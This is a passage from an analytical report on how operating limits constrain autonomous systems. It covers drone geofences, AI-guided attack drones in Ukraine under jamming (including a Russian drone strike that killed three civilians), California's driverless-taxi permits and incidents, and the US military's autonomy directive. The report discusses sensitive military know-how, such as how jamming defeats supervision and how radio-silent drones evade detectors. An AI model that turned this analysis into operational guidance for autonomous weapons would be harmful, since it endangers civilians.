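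| Limit | Who draws it | How fast it can change | Who grants exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI's no-fly zones, until January 2025 | DJI | When the owner installs an update | DJI, after manual review |
| DJI's warning zones, since then | The FAA | When the app receives new FAA data | The FAA, often at once |
| Proposed zones over sensitive sites | The site's owner asks, the FAA decides | At least 30 days of comment, then a five-year term | The rule itself, for qualified operators; officials, for the most sensitive sites |
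| Border restriction, October 2026 | Three federal departments | The same day | Federal authorities |
| Proposed Part 108 areas | The operator, with FAA approval | When the FAA approves a new area | The FAA |

Exceptions may be harder to put into software than boundaries. Under the FAA's proposal, a certificated operator could fly a drone across a standard zone if the operator notifies the site, the drone broadcasts Remote ID and the crossing takes the shortest practicable time. A drone inspecting power lines might qualify when a hobbyist's drone on the same path would not. A geofence that checks only position would have to treat both drones the same way. To distinguish them, the software would need a current record of who is flying, under which certificate and whether the site has received notice. An error in any of these could ground the inspector or let the hobbyist through.

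## Attack drones in Ukraine under jamming

Both armies in Ukraine jam satellite navigation and radio links along the front, so attack drones there regularly lose the two signals on which most of their limits depend. A geofence works only while the drone can determine its position, and an operator can call off an attack only while the radio link holds. Engineers on both sides have responded by making the drones more autonomous.

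The most common attack drone is a small first-person-view model that a pilot flies by video. Its link is most likely to fail at the end of the flight, when the drone drops behind trees and buildings that block the signal and nears the jammers that defenders tend to put beside whatever they want to protect. A pilot can steer a drone for 20 kilometres and lose the picture a few seconds before impact.

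### Abort, continue or search

A drone that has lost its link can abort by landing, turning back or crashing. It can also continue to a target that a person has already chosen, or search for a target itself.

| After the link fails | Ukraine, 2025–26 | Russia, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| The drone aborts | The usual result without on-board guidance | The same |
| It continues to a chosen target | In regular use | In regular use |
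| It searches for a target | Official tests, and unconfirmed reports of wider use | Tests, one of which killed three civilians |

Aborting an attack wastes the drone and leaves its explosives wherever it comes down, so armies look for alternatives. One is to control the drone through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect. Bohdan, a pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanised Brigade, expected cables to become more common. He told Euromaidan Press that the AI targeting that his unit had tested was "still raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving vehicles badly.

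The main alternative is terminal guidance, which Varenikova (2026) describes in the New York Times as a system in which a weapon locks onto a target and completes the strike without further human intervention. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot recalled hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away, and said that this would have been impossible without such guidance. In 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment likewise said in August 2026 that drones can now finish a mission after Russian jamming cuts them off. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, until recently neither side used machine vision at scale before the last stage of an attack, when an operator had already chosen the target.

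CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* has the best figures on success, and draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Autonomous navigation raised the success rate of strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%, and units that had needed eight or nine drones per target often needed only one or two. These figures roughly agree, since one success takes about seven drones on average at a 15% success rate and 1.3 at 75%.

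However, these figures come from the people who make and use the drones, and they cover the war up to the end of 2024. A drone could count as successful if it landed within a "reasonable radius" rather than hitting a specific point, and the figures do not show how often the target was the right one. The technology was still rare in 2024. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, about one for every 200 it built.

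Varenikova reports that since November 2025, Ukrainian interceptor drones have also made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones, the long-range attack drones Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. These strikes are easy to justify because a Shahed has no one aboard and few harmless objects in the sky look like one.

Evidence that drones search for their own targets is weaker. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reports a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry who owns a drone company. He said that in a test two years earlier, drones in "Terminator mode" had killed Russian soldiers with no link to an operator. The company has not repeated the trial, according to AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. The claim comes from a drone maker, and Small Wars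 Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats it as unconfirmed.

More recent reports concern drones from Swift Beat, a company owned by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) reports that soldiers in Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said the company's Bumblebee drone could work with or without a pilot, including under jamming. Trench Art's *More Of Ukraine's A.I. Drones Roam Deeper Into The Russian Logistical Zone* (2026) says that Swift Beat's larger Hornet drones "autonomously hunt" for Russian supply trucks up to 100 miles behind the front. *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), an opinion article in The Straits Times, says that Hornets struck targets in Mariupol in June without human intervention.

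It is hard to tell from such phrases whether a person approved each strike. CSIS found that Ukrainians often call a drone autonomous when it is merely unmanned or can navigate by itself. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said more specifically that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

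The evidence is much better than for the Kargu-2 in Libya, where nobody produced wreckage that could show how the drone had attacked. Ukrainian investigators found that the Molniya drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. The one that killed the three civilians was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Each drone contained a small Nvidia computer. The Russians had not encrypted the one that the investigators examined, so they could see its stored images of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object it would attack. New York Times reporters saw the wreckage of two of the drones and photographed the computers. However, they did not publish pictures of the wreckage of the drone that killed the civilians, and almost all the technical findings come from Ukrainian officials and experts.

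On this account, an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and pick out a propane tank when it got close. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before it arrived.

The attack was therefore limited to a narrow area, a narrow type of target and a single warhead. The recognition software may have made no mistake. The danger came from sending an explosive drone to a petrol station, ordinarily a civilian object, in an inhabited city. A pilot with a video feed might have steered around the building or noticed the people, but one under orders to hit the station might have carried on.

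The case also shows that there is not always a clear line between continuing to a chosen target and searching for one. A person chose the station and left the drone to choose the tank. If the operator had named a street or a district instead, the same software would have been choosing among far more objects.

Three days before the deaths, Zakharchenko (2026) reported in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that the new drones might escape conventional drone detectors. A detector that relies on radio signals cannot pick up a drone that sends none, so people on the ground may get less warning. Restricting the supply of parts also offers little protection, because buyers can get the computer through resale markets even though Nvidia does not sell it in Russia (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*).

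### What jamming does to each limit

Without satellite navigation, a drone can estimate its position from its speed, heading and time in the air, but the errors add up. If the estimate drifts by 2% of the distance flown, a figure chosen for illustration, it is wrong by 400 metres after 20 kilometres. If a commander has confined the drone to a square 2 kilometres wide, a 400-metre margin on each side leaves only 36% of the square safe to use. After 40 kilometres the error is 800 metres and the usable share is 4%, and after 50 kilometres no part of the square is safe. Even if the drone strayed outside the square, its log would still place the whole flight inside, because it records the estimated position.

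A drone can correct the drift by matching camera images of the ground to stored pictures. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian defence technology adviser, warned in October that Russia had fitted its long-range Geran drones with such a system (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*). The correction that lets a drone reach its target under jamming could also keep it inside a boundary, so on-board autonomy can strengthen a limit as well as weaken one. But the method works only if the ground resembles the stored pictures, and snow or a month of shelling can change it a great deal.

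Jamming affects human supervision most, because the enemy can turn a mission that a commander approved as supervised into an unsupervised one at any moment. Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets in the final stages of interception, according to *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, an article from the government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media. A drone is most likely to lose its link during those stages. A unit can obey the rule by aborting whenever the link drops, or it can try to satisfy the rule by verifying the target earlier, with older information.

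Better software makes it more tempting to check the target earlier, from farther away. CSIS reports that drones could once recognise targets from 300 metres, and can now do so from about 1 kilometre on average in combat and 2 kilometres in good conditions. At an assumed 100 km/h, a drone that loses its link just after locking on at 300 metres flies unsupervised for 11 seconds. From 2 kilometres it flies unsupervised for 72 seconds, long enough for a car a kilometre away to reach the target at 50 km/h.

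Under jamming, a drone with 30 minutes of battery power, flying at 100 kilometres per hour, can still travel no more than 50 kilometres, and a single warhead still limits it to one strike. But the drone could reach any point in a circle of about 7,850 square kilometres, and the battery does not limit where in that circle it spends its time. What it strikes then depends mainly on the target profile.

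### Describing the battlefield in advance

A profile based on a vehicle's shape works poorly in a war where both armies drive Soviet-designed tanks and reuse the ones they capture. Soldiers paint recognition marks on their vehicles, but mud covers the marks and the enemy can copy them. A drone that searches for tanks therefore depends on its boundary to keep it away from friendly ones. If the front line shifts by a kilometre after someone programs the flight, or the position estimate is wrong by 400 metres, the drone may treat a friendly tank as a target.

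Behind the front, it is hard to tell soldiers from civilians. Trucks carry food to shops as well as ammunition, and an army short of vehicles may use the same models as a grocer. The ICRC considers generalised profiles ill suited to objects like these, which become military targets only because of how they are used. The reported Hornet missions against supply trucks raise this problem unless a person looks at each truck before the strike.

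Camouflage and the seasons change what a camera sees. Ukrainian developers deal with this by training small models on small sets of images, which they can update quickly. CSIS says these models need continuous battlefield data to stay accurate. It also says the software can see through some decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but that sensors malfunction in harsh weather and the systems have trouble tracking fast or camouflaged targets.

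Fast updates make the limits harder to set, because every retraining may change the chance of a mistake, which is p in the model of false engagements. A commander who receives new software on Monday and launches on Tuesday is relying on an error rate that nobody has had time to measure under that week's conditions.

### Areas treated as empty of civilians

A commander who cannot trust the profile can instead choose an area where everyone is an enemy. In the 2024 test, an extreme example of this approach, ten quadcopters flew to an area near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town in eastern Ukraine, set to attack whatever they detected. According to AVbrief, Kokhanovskyy said that the people who launched them knew the drones would kill everything they found there. Protecting civilians depended almost entirely on the choice of area, and the quadcopters' short battery life presumably set the time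 limit.

Operators afterwards flew other drones into the area to inspect the results, and Kokhanovskyy said that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. This is some evidence of whom the drones hit, but little evidence of whether the area had been free of civilians, because people in cellars do not appear on video. Some residents have stayed in front-line towns throughout the war and have to come out for water and food.

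An invented example shows how hard it is to confirm that an area is empty. Suppose that one resident leaves a cellar for ten minutes once a day, at a random time. A reconnaissance drone that watches for an hour has about a 5% chance of seeing that person. An attack drone that then searches for 20 minutes has about a 2% chance of being there while the resident is outside. A commander who judges each mission separately might find that risk acceptable every time, but over 50 missions, the chance that at least one coincides with the resident's daily trip is about 65%.

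People live and drive around Mariupol under Russian occupation, so the roads there can't be treated as empty. If the reports about the Hornets are right, the limits that protect these people are the target profile and whatever supervision the communications link allows. Independent investigators can rarely work in occupied territory or on an active battlefield, so the main evidence about who was in the area comes from the army that attacked it or the army that held it.

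### Are the limits loosening?

One view is that autonomy at the end of a flight changes little. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, distinguish two forms of it. In one, the weapon makes the final selection within specific parameters people have already set, as Brimstone does. In the other, autonomy is a fallback that completes the mission if jamming cuts the link. They argue that neither involves a weapon roaming over a vast area in search of targets, and that the remaining concerns are mostly about reliability and mistakes. They take those concerns seriously, noting that a South Korean missile's targeting software learned from more than 800,000 images, equivalent to less than ten hours of film.

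The ICRC partly agrees. Under its definition, a weapon that merely locks onto a target defined beforehand is not an autonomous weapon, so its analysis does not cover most of the terminal guidance used in Ukraine. It is concerned that armed forces are loosening the constraints on where autonomous weapons may operate and what they may attack. A propane tank in a city and a truck on a public road are very different from the missiles, radars and warships that have been the usual targets.

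The first view still holds for most flights. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reported in June that pilots still flew drones by hand until the last stretch. But Wood and colleagues deliberately leave out how context affects particular uses, though they acknowledge that context usually matters more than the system itself. The Molniya in Zaporizhzhia apparently stayed within choices that people had made beforehand, and three civilians died. Such choices protect people only if whoever makes them carefully considers who is nearby.

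The trend supports the ICRC. CSIS found that at the end of 2024 people still made engagement decisions and full autonomy had not reached the battlefield. By the summer of 2026 both sides were testing drones that choose their own targets. In the opinion article *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), Amy McAuliffe worries that battlefield incentives will push human targeting aside completely. The incentive is strong, because an army whose drones must wait for a person's approval loses them to jamming. Commanders also have reasons to hold back, since a drone that picks its own target may hit a friendly vehicle or be wasted on a wreck. Valle judges that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily.

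Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh quoted by UNITED24 Media, thinks the human check is an illusion because operators come under pressure to defer to the machine. If so, losing the link to the operator would matter less than it seems. His argument applies better to someone who approves a computer's suggestions than to a pilot who finds the target by camera and steers the drone towards it.

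The difference between a piloted drone and one that has lost its link matters most when the target is a person. Varenikova reports that some AI systems can single out enemy soldiers, and the ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. CSIS quotes a Russian prisoner who saw only drones on the battlefield and no Ukrainian soldiers until the moment of surrender. A pilot watching a video feed can see raised hands and turn the drone away. A drone that has lost its link would have to recognise the gesture by itself, and nobody could stop it.

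## Driverless taxis in California

Driverless taxis in California are the best-documented case of a regulator limiting where, when, how fast and in what weather a robot may operate. The companies must report these limits to the state, which publishes many of the filings. Outsiders can therefore learn far more about the taxis than about attack drones in Ukraine.

Two agencies regulate driverless taxis in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) judges whether a car is safe to drive itself on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates companies that carry passengers, decides whether a company may charge for driverless rides. A company needs a deployment permit from the DMV before it can get one from the CPUC.

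### How a company declares its limits

A company starts by declaring its operational design domain, the conditions its cars are designed for. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the state's 2026 rules, the company must list conditions that the cars cannot handle reliably, such as certain weather or types of road, and explain how a car recognises bad weather. It must also certify that its cars are unable to drive themselves outside the domain.

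A car may still end up outside its operating limits, so the company must describe what happens then. A person in the car or working remotely may take over. The car may also bring itself to a "minimal risk condition", which in practice means a controlled stop, away from moving traffic if possible. Or it may drive on until it reaches a safe place to stop. Designers of drone geofences face much the same choice.

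The company must then supply evidence. Fredly (2026) reports in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* that makers of light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. They must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe. To add new areas, road types or hours, or to drop a weather restriction, a company needs new approval and at least 25,000 test miles across the domain it is requesting.

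It can raise its top speed by up to 15 mph without a new DMV application. That is a large allowance, because going from 35 to 50 mph doubles the braking distance. The CPUC was stricter with Cruise, which was owned mainly by General Motors. *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) required Cruise to get an updated passenger safety plan approved before any change to its speed range, hours, area, road types or weather conditions.

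If the DMV finds an imminent hazard, it can also immediately cut a company's area, hours, road types or fleet, or order the company to put a person back in the car. Since July 2026, companies have had to certify that they will direct their cars away from an area within two minutes of a message from an emergency official, so a fire chief can set a temporary geofence around a burning building.

The domains differ greatly. The table combines Cruise's 2022 permit and Waymo's 2026 domain with entries from the current list published by the California DMV (2026).

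| | Place | Hours | Top speed | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise taxis, June 2022 | Selected San Francisco streets outside the downtown core | 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | 30 mph | No heavy rain, fog or smoke, and no hail, sleet or snow |
| Mercedes-Benz cars, November 2026 | Freeways and highways in four metropolitan areas, and two long-distance routes | Daytime | 40 mph | No flooded highways, snowstorms, or heavy smoke, dust or fog |
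| Nuro vehicles, November 2026 | San Mateo and Santa Clara counties | Any | 25–35 mph | Dry or wet roads, light rain, light to moderate fog |
| Waymo taxis, August 2026 | Most of the Bay Area, Sacramento, and southern California from Los Angeles to the border | Any | Any legal speed | All rain and fog, but no widespread snow or ice |

A car can check its position, the time and its speed against such a list. Checking whether rain is "heavy" or fog is "moderate" is much harder, because someone first has to define those terms.

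### What engineers mean by a domain

The main standard, J3016 from the engineering society SAE International, sorts automated driving into levels from 0 to 5. A Level 4 car drives itself within a design domain, which can include restrictions on environment, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. A Level 5 car would have no such limit. J3016 has no template for describing a domain, but ISO 34503, published by the International Organization for Standardization in 2023, supplies a shared vocabulary. It groups conditions into scenery (such as roads and junctions), environment (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic).

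In *Setting AI in context* (2022), Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues asked 13 people who write these descriptions what made the work difficult, interviewing each for about an hour. Seven worked for suppliers of parts and sensors, four for carmakers, one for a research company and one for the Swedish transport authority. The researchers sorted the answers into themes, presented these to a focus group of four interviewees, and kept the ones that a majority accepted.

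None of the 13 interviewees was entirely sure what a "context definition" for automated driving was. All accepted the SAE definition of a design domain but complained that there was no standard format. Ten wanted the definition to highlight road and lane conditions explicitly. The interviewees worked in different orders. One started with what the car was supposed to do, explored where it would do it, and derived the domain from that. Another started with a domain, dropped the uses that didn't fit, and widened the domain as the team learned what the system could handle.

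The interviewees had no agreed way to tell when a domain was complete. Phrases such as "good weather" meant different things to different teams. Engineers made assumptions without recording them as assumptions, so their colleagues took them for facts. Those who programmed the car's functions often had little part in defining where those functions would have to work. As a result, developers tended to start with too narrow a domain and extend it in small steps.

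The study describes problems at a few companies, mostly one supplier, so it cannot show how common they are. A shared vocabulary like ISO 34503's should help with the complaints about format, but not with conditions nobody thought of. California requires a company to certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside their context, yet the interviewees knew of no good practice for determining whether a system was still within its context.

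### Cruise

In June 2022 Cruise received California's first permit to charge passengers for rides with nobody at the wheel. The CPUC announced a service of 30 cars within the limits shown in the table. The cars also had to avoid railway crossings and lanes shared with light rail. Relying on these limits, the agency judged Cruise's safety plan reasonable for quiet overnight streets, but warned that it might not be enough for a larger service.

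The CPUC acknowledged how little it knew. Driverless and supervised cars had covered fewer than 2 million miles in its pilot passenger programmes, and Cruise accounted for less than 1% of them. CPUC staff could not say whether the technology's safety benefits outweighed its risks. San Francisco had complained that Cruise's cars stopped in traffic lanes to let passengers in and out. The agency agreed that this could be dangerous but could not measure the danger because collision records leave out near misses.

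San Francisco, Oakland, Sacramento and Los Angeles wanted Cruise to get approval before adding cars to the original 30. The CPUC acknowledged that a larger fleet might affect safety but did not require approval for one. Cruise did need approval to change the hours, area, speeds or weather conditions in which it operated.

In August 2023 the CPUC allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On the evening of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman at a downtown junction and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet and injuring her seriously. Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, finding that its cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding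 Cruise's taxi service at the end of 2024.

The crash happened within the permitted conditions, on an ordinary city street, at a legal speed and without heavy rain or fog. The original permit would have kept the car away, because it excluded downtown and the service did not start until 10 p.m. But another driver could have knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car at midnight in a quieter district. The limits reduced how often a car would encounter pedestrians, without helping it recognise that someone was underneath it.

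Pulling over is also one of the responses the DMV's current rules suggest for a car in difficulty. It is usually right, since a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash, but in this case the car would have done less harm by staying where it was.

### Waymo's larger domain

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, expanded its California domain in three steps. In the first, the DMV gave its approval on 11 January 2024, Waymo then filed *Advice Letter 0002* (2024), and the CPUC approved the expansion on 1 March. The second step took from 17 March to 19 May 2025. The third was much larger, covering parts of 17 counties according to Gizmodo's list. The DMV approved it on 21 November 2025, and the CPUC issued its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) almost nine months later, on 14 August.

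*Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Waymo planned to expand gradually after the approval, starting with San Diego. But the domain it declared in August was very broad. Waymo (2026) listed freeways, city streets, rural roads, car parks and driveways, all speed limits, and all rain and fog. The only weather it ruled out for driverless operation was widespread snow or ice.

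By November 2026 Waymo was running taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas, or 13 by CNN's count, and used freeways in five of them. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo claims its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. Waymo compares its crashes per mile driven with nobody at the wheel to estimates for human drivers in the same cities, which are based on police records and adjusted for where its cars drive.

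Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same cities is much fairer than using a national average, which would include snowstorms and country roads that the taxis avoid. But the overall injury rate can be good even if the rate in a small part of the domain is bad. Suppose that human drivers have the same injury rate everywhere, and that Waymo's cars are five times as dangerous as human drivers on one mile in every hundred. If the cars had 87% fewer injury crashes on the other 99 miles, Waymo could still report an 82% reduction overall. The figures are therefore good evidence that the service as a whole prevents injuries, but only weak evidence of how safely it handles any particular hazard.

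### Hazards that the limits missed

On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that the staff fell behind, and cars stood still at junctions, blocking traffic. Waymo suspended the service, then updated the software so that cars would receive information about regional power cuts and proceed with less help.

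None of the cars had left its operating domain. The remote staff could easily have handled a few cars at a few traffic lights without power, but not a large fleet facing hundreds of such lights. Cities had wanted the CPUC to review any growth in Cruise's fleet mainly because they worried about cars stopping in traffic lanes. The power cut gave them a second reason to want these reviews, because every added car relied on the same remote staff.

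In Austin, Texas, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The company updated its software in the autumn of 2025, but the school district reported more violations, and Waymo issued a recall in December. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were running, but Waymo declined. A limit on hours would have protected the children even if the software still made mistakes around stopped buses, but it would also have taken the taxis away from everyone at the busiest times of day.

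Floods exposed a gap in how operating limits describe weather. SFist (2026) reported in May that Waymo had halted service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, two weeks after a recall for the same problem. Rain and standing water are different conditions, since a street can flood after the rain has stopped. The Mercedes-Benz operating domain in California explicitly excludes flooded highways.

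Construction zones caused the most persistent trouble. Waymo took its taxis off freeways in the same month. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 incidents in which cars entered closed work zones in Phoenix and the Bay Area, some after passing ramp-closure signs. Waymo recalled about 4,000 vehicles. The federal road safety agency's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the cars failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. In the second case, a car might have detected the cones but driven through them to avoid something else.

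Waymo resumed freeway service later in the year. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front to stop it. On 11 November the DMV removed freeways from Waymo's permit, citing "recurring incursions" by the company's vehicles "into active construction zones" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. It said there were no injuries or collisions on Highway 101.

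The freeway ban covers far more road than the hazard does, because most stretches of freeway have no roadworks at any given time. Banning only work zones would be better targeted, but the cars would have to recognise the zones, which Waymo's cars had failed to do. An official map of closures could help if road crews kept it current to the minute. Until the cars can recognise work zones or rely on such a map, a ban on all freeways is the limit they can reliably follow.

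Waymo's taxis still run on ordinary streets, although the DMV could have suspended the whole service, as it did with Cruise. To return to freeways, the company must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and the DMV has set no date for this.

### How many tests would be enough

Listing conditions is easier than testing every combination of them. Suppose that ten conditions matter, such as rain, light and traffic density, and that each has five levels. The number of combinations is

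5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

Engineers also need many trials in each. If a car fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, known as the 95% upper bound:

p ≈ 3/n

To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the company needs about 47,000 trials in total.

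Testing every combination 30,000 times would take about 293 billion trials. If each trial is one mile, 4,000 cars each driving 200 miles a day would take about a thousand years to complete them. As with the drones in Ukraine, software updates would weaken the evidence already collected.

By the same formula, completing the 50,000 driverless test miles California requires without a serious failure shows only that such failures happen less than once in about 16,700 miles. Cruise drove under 20,000 miles in the CPUC's pilots in 2022, so even a perfect record there would have ruled out only a rate above about one failure in 6,700 miles. If, for illustration, human drivers had one serious crash per million miles, a company would need 3 million miles without one to show that its cars were no worse. The DMV therefore needs the safety case as well as the mileage.

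Engineers can shorten the task by assuming that failures depend on no more than two conditions. Each trial sets all ten conditions, so it tests 45 pairs. Two conditions with five levels each have 25 settings, so about 750,000 evenly spread trials would test every setting of every pair 30,000 times. This is far more practical, but some failures depend on more than two conditions. A car might handle any two of a work zone, a swerving lorry and a wet road, but fail when all three coincide.

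### Expanding in small steps

Companies at first avoid most combinations of conditions by limiting where and when their cars drive. Driving only at night, in good weather, on slow streets in one district fixes many of the conditions. If six of the ten are fixed at one level, 625 combinations remain, and testing them to the same standard takes 18.75 million trials instead of 293 billion. Thirty cars driving 200 miles a day would still need more than eight years, so companies also rely on simulation and on evidence from similar conditions.

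Suppose a company then lets its cars drive in light rain as well as dry weather. This adds another 625 combinations, but the cars have already driven the same streets at the same hours and speeds. If rain affects the cars in ways the engineers understand, they can concentrate on wet brakes and blurred cameras and reuse much of the earlier evidence. California's rules allow for this by requiring 25,000 miles of driving for an extension instead of 50,000.

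Small steps also limit the damage from mistakes. If a fault appears once in a million miles, a company with a small fleet may discover it after one accident, whereas a national fleet might have several on the same day. The company can then stop, examine the recordings and correct the software. California requires each car to record sensor data for at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep the data for three years.

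This method is weakest for events that are rare or depend on the size of the fleet. A year of careful driving in San Francisco might pass without a large power cut, and a pilot service of 30 cars would not have shown how hundreds of cars could overwhelm the remote staff. The size of each step matters too. Cruise went from selected streets at night to the whole city at any hour in 14 months, which changed the traffic, the number of pedestrians and the area.

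Gradual expansion also requires that conditions change slowly and that nobody tries to make the car fail. An army facing an enemy has neither advantage. Military testing can begin on empty ranges and move to harder terrain, but soldiers cannot spend a year driving test vehicles around a town that the enemy holds. An enemy also looks for combinations of conditions that nobody tested. If a weapon failed in one combination in a thousand, and the combinations occurred at random and equally often, it would fail on about one mission in a thousand. But an enemy who discovers a combination that makes the weapon fail, perhaps a certain decoy under a certain camouflage net, can produce it on every mission.

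Armies also find it harder than taxi companies do to stop and learn. Waymo lost some fares when it withdrew from freeways. In Iraq in 2003, restrictions imposed after two friendly-fire losses effectively took the Patriot batteries out of the war. A loitering munition also destroys its own recordings when it strikes. Commanders can still copy part of the taxi companies' method by first using a new weapon at sea or in empty desert, against one type of target and with an operator watching. But the enemy will have had time to study the weapon before each move to a new area.

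## The US military's rule on autonomy in weapons

California's regulators approve the conditions in which a private company's cars may drive themselves, but the US Department of Defense has no outside regulator for its weapons. Its own officials decide whether the weapons it develops are fit for use. They follow Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, an internal policy that binds the department's staff but is not a law. The department issued the first version in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023.

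Both versions require designers to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They cover lethal and non-lethal weapons, from design and testing through use in combat. They exclude unguided munitions, cyber weapons and mines, even though mines fit the directive's broad definition of an autonomous weapon.

### From a time limit to a time and a place

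| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What each engagement must stay within | A time frame that matches the commander's and operator's intentions | A time frame, a geographic area and other relevant environmental and operational constraints, all matching those intentions |
| If the weapon cannot comply | End the engagement, or seek human input before continuing | End the engagement, or obtain operator input before continuing |
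| What testing, training and doctrine must do | "Ensure" that weapons meet the standard | "Provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Who may request an urgent waiver | Three officials, joined by "and" | Four officials, joined by "or" |

Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the area limit is new and that "ensure" has become "provide sufficient confidence". The new wording is more realistic because no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in every place, but somebody now has to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

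Adding the area closed a gap in the 2012 version. A loitering munition that flew at 180 km/h and always stopped on time after ten minutes would have met the 2012 time requirement even if it had strayed 30 kilometres from where its user wanted it. Under the 2023 version, its designers must also give it a way to stay within an area. The directive does not list any of the "other" constraints, but they could cover weather, light, altitude or the presence of friendly aircraft.

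Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the revision, called it "not a major policy change" and said that it did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense a few days later broadly agreed, saying that the revision had turned a vague review process into a usable procedure without imposing major new limits.

### Stop or ask

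Suppose a commander sends a munition to search a 20-square-kilometre area for missile launchers, and wants the search finished by 3 p.m. because friendly troops will then enter the area. At 2.50 p.m. jamming cuts off the munition's satellite navigation, and it can no longer determine whether it is inside the area. It must end the engagement or get an operator's decision before continuing. If jamming has also cut the radio link, the munition cannot get that decision and must end the engagement.

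The rule works only if the weapon can detect that it has a problem. A clock can trigger a stop very reliably, but a navigation system that has drifted without detecting the error will not trigger one. If the commander intended to strike only while the road was free of civilians, the weapon may have no sensor that could detect civilians on it.

It is also not entirely clear what the time limit covers, because the directive does not define "engagement". A loitering munition might search for nine hours and dive for ten seconds. If only the dive counts as the engagement, the rule hardly limits the search. Counting from activation makes more sense, since a commander who wants the shooting to be over by 3 p.m. cares when the last strike happens, not how long it takes.

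Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected. The 2012 version required designers to make sure that such a weapon, if carried on an uncrewed vehicle, would not start selecting targets itself when communications failed. A weapon without that safeguard needed senior approval. The 2023 version omits the safeguard requirement, but it requires senior approval for any weapon with a mode in which it is "intended to function" autonomously. A drone deliberately designed to select its own targets when jammed therefore needs approval under either version. The older wording was stricter about accidents, because it also required designers to prevent a weapon from doing this unintentionally.

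### Which weapons need senior approval

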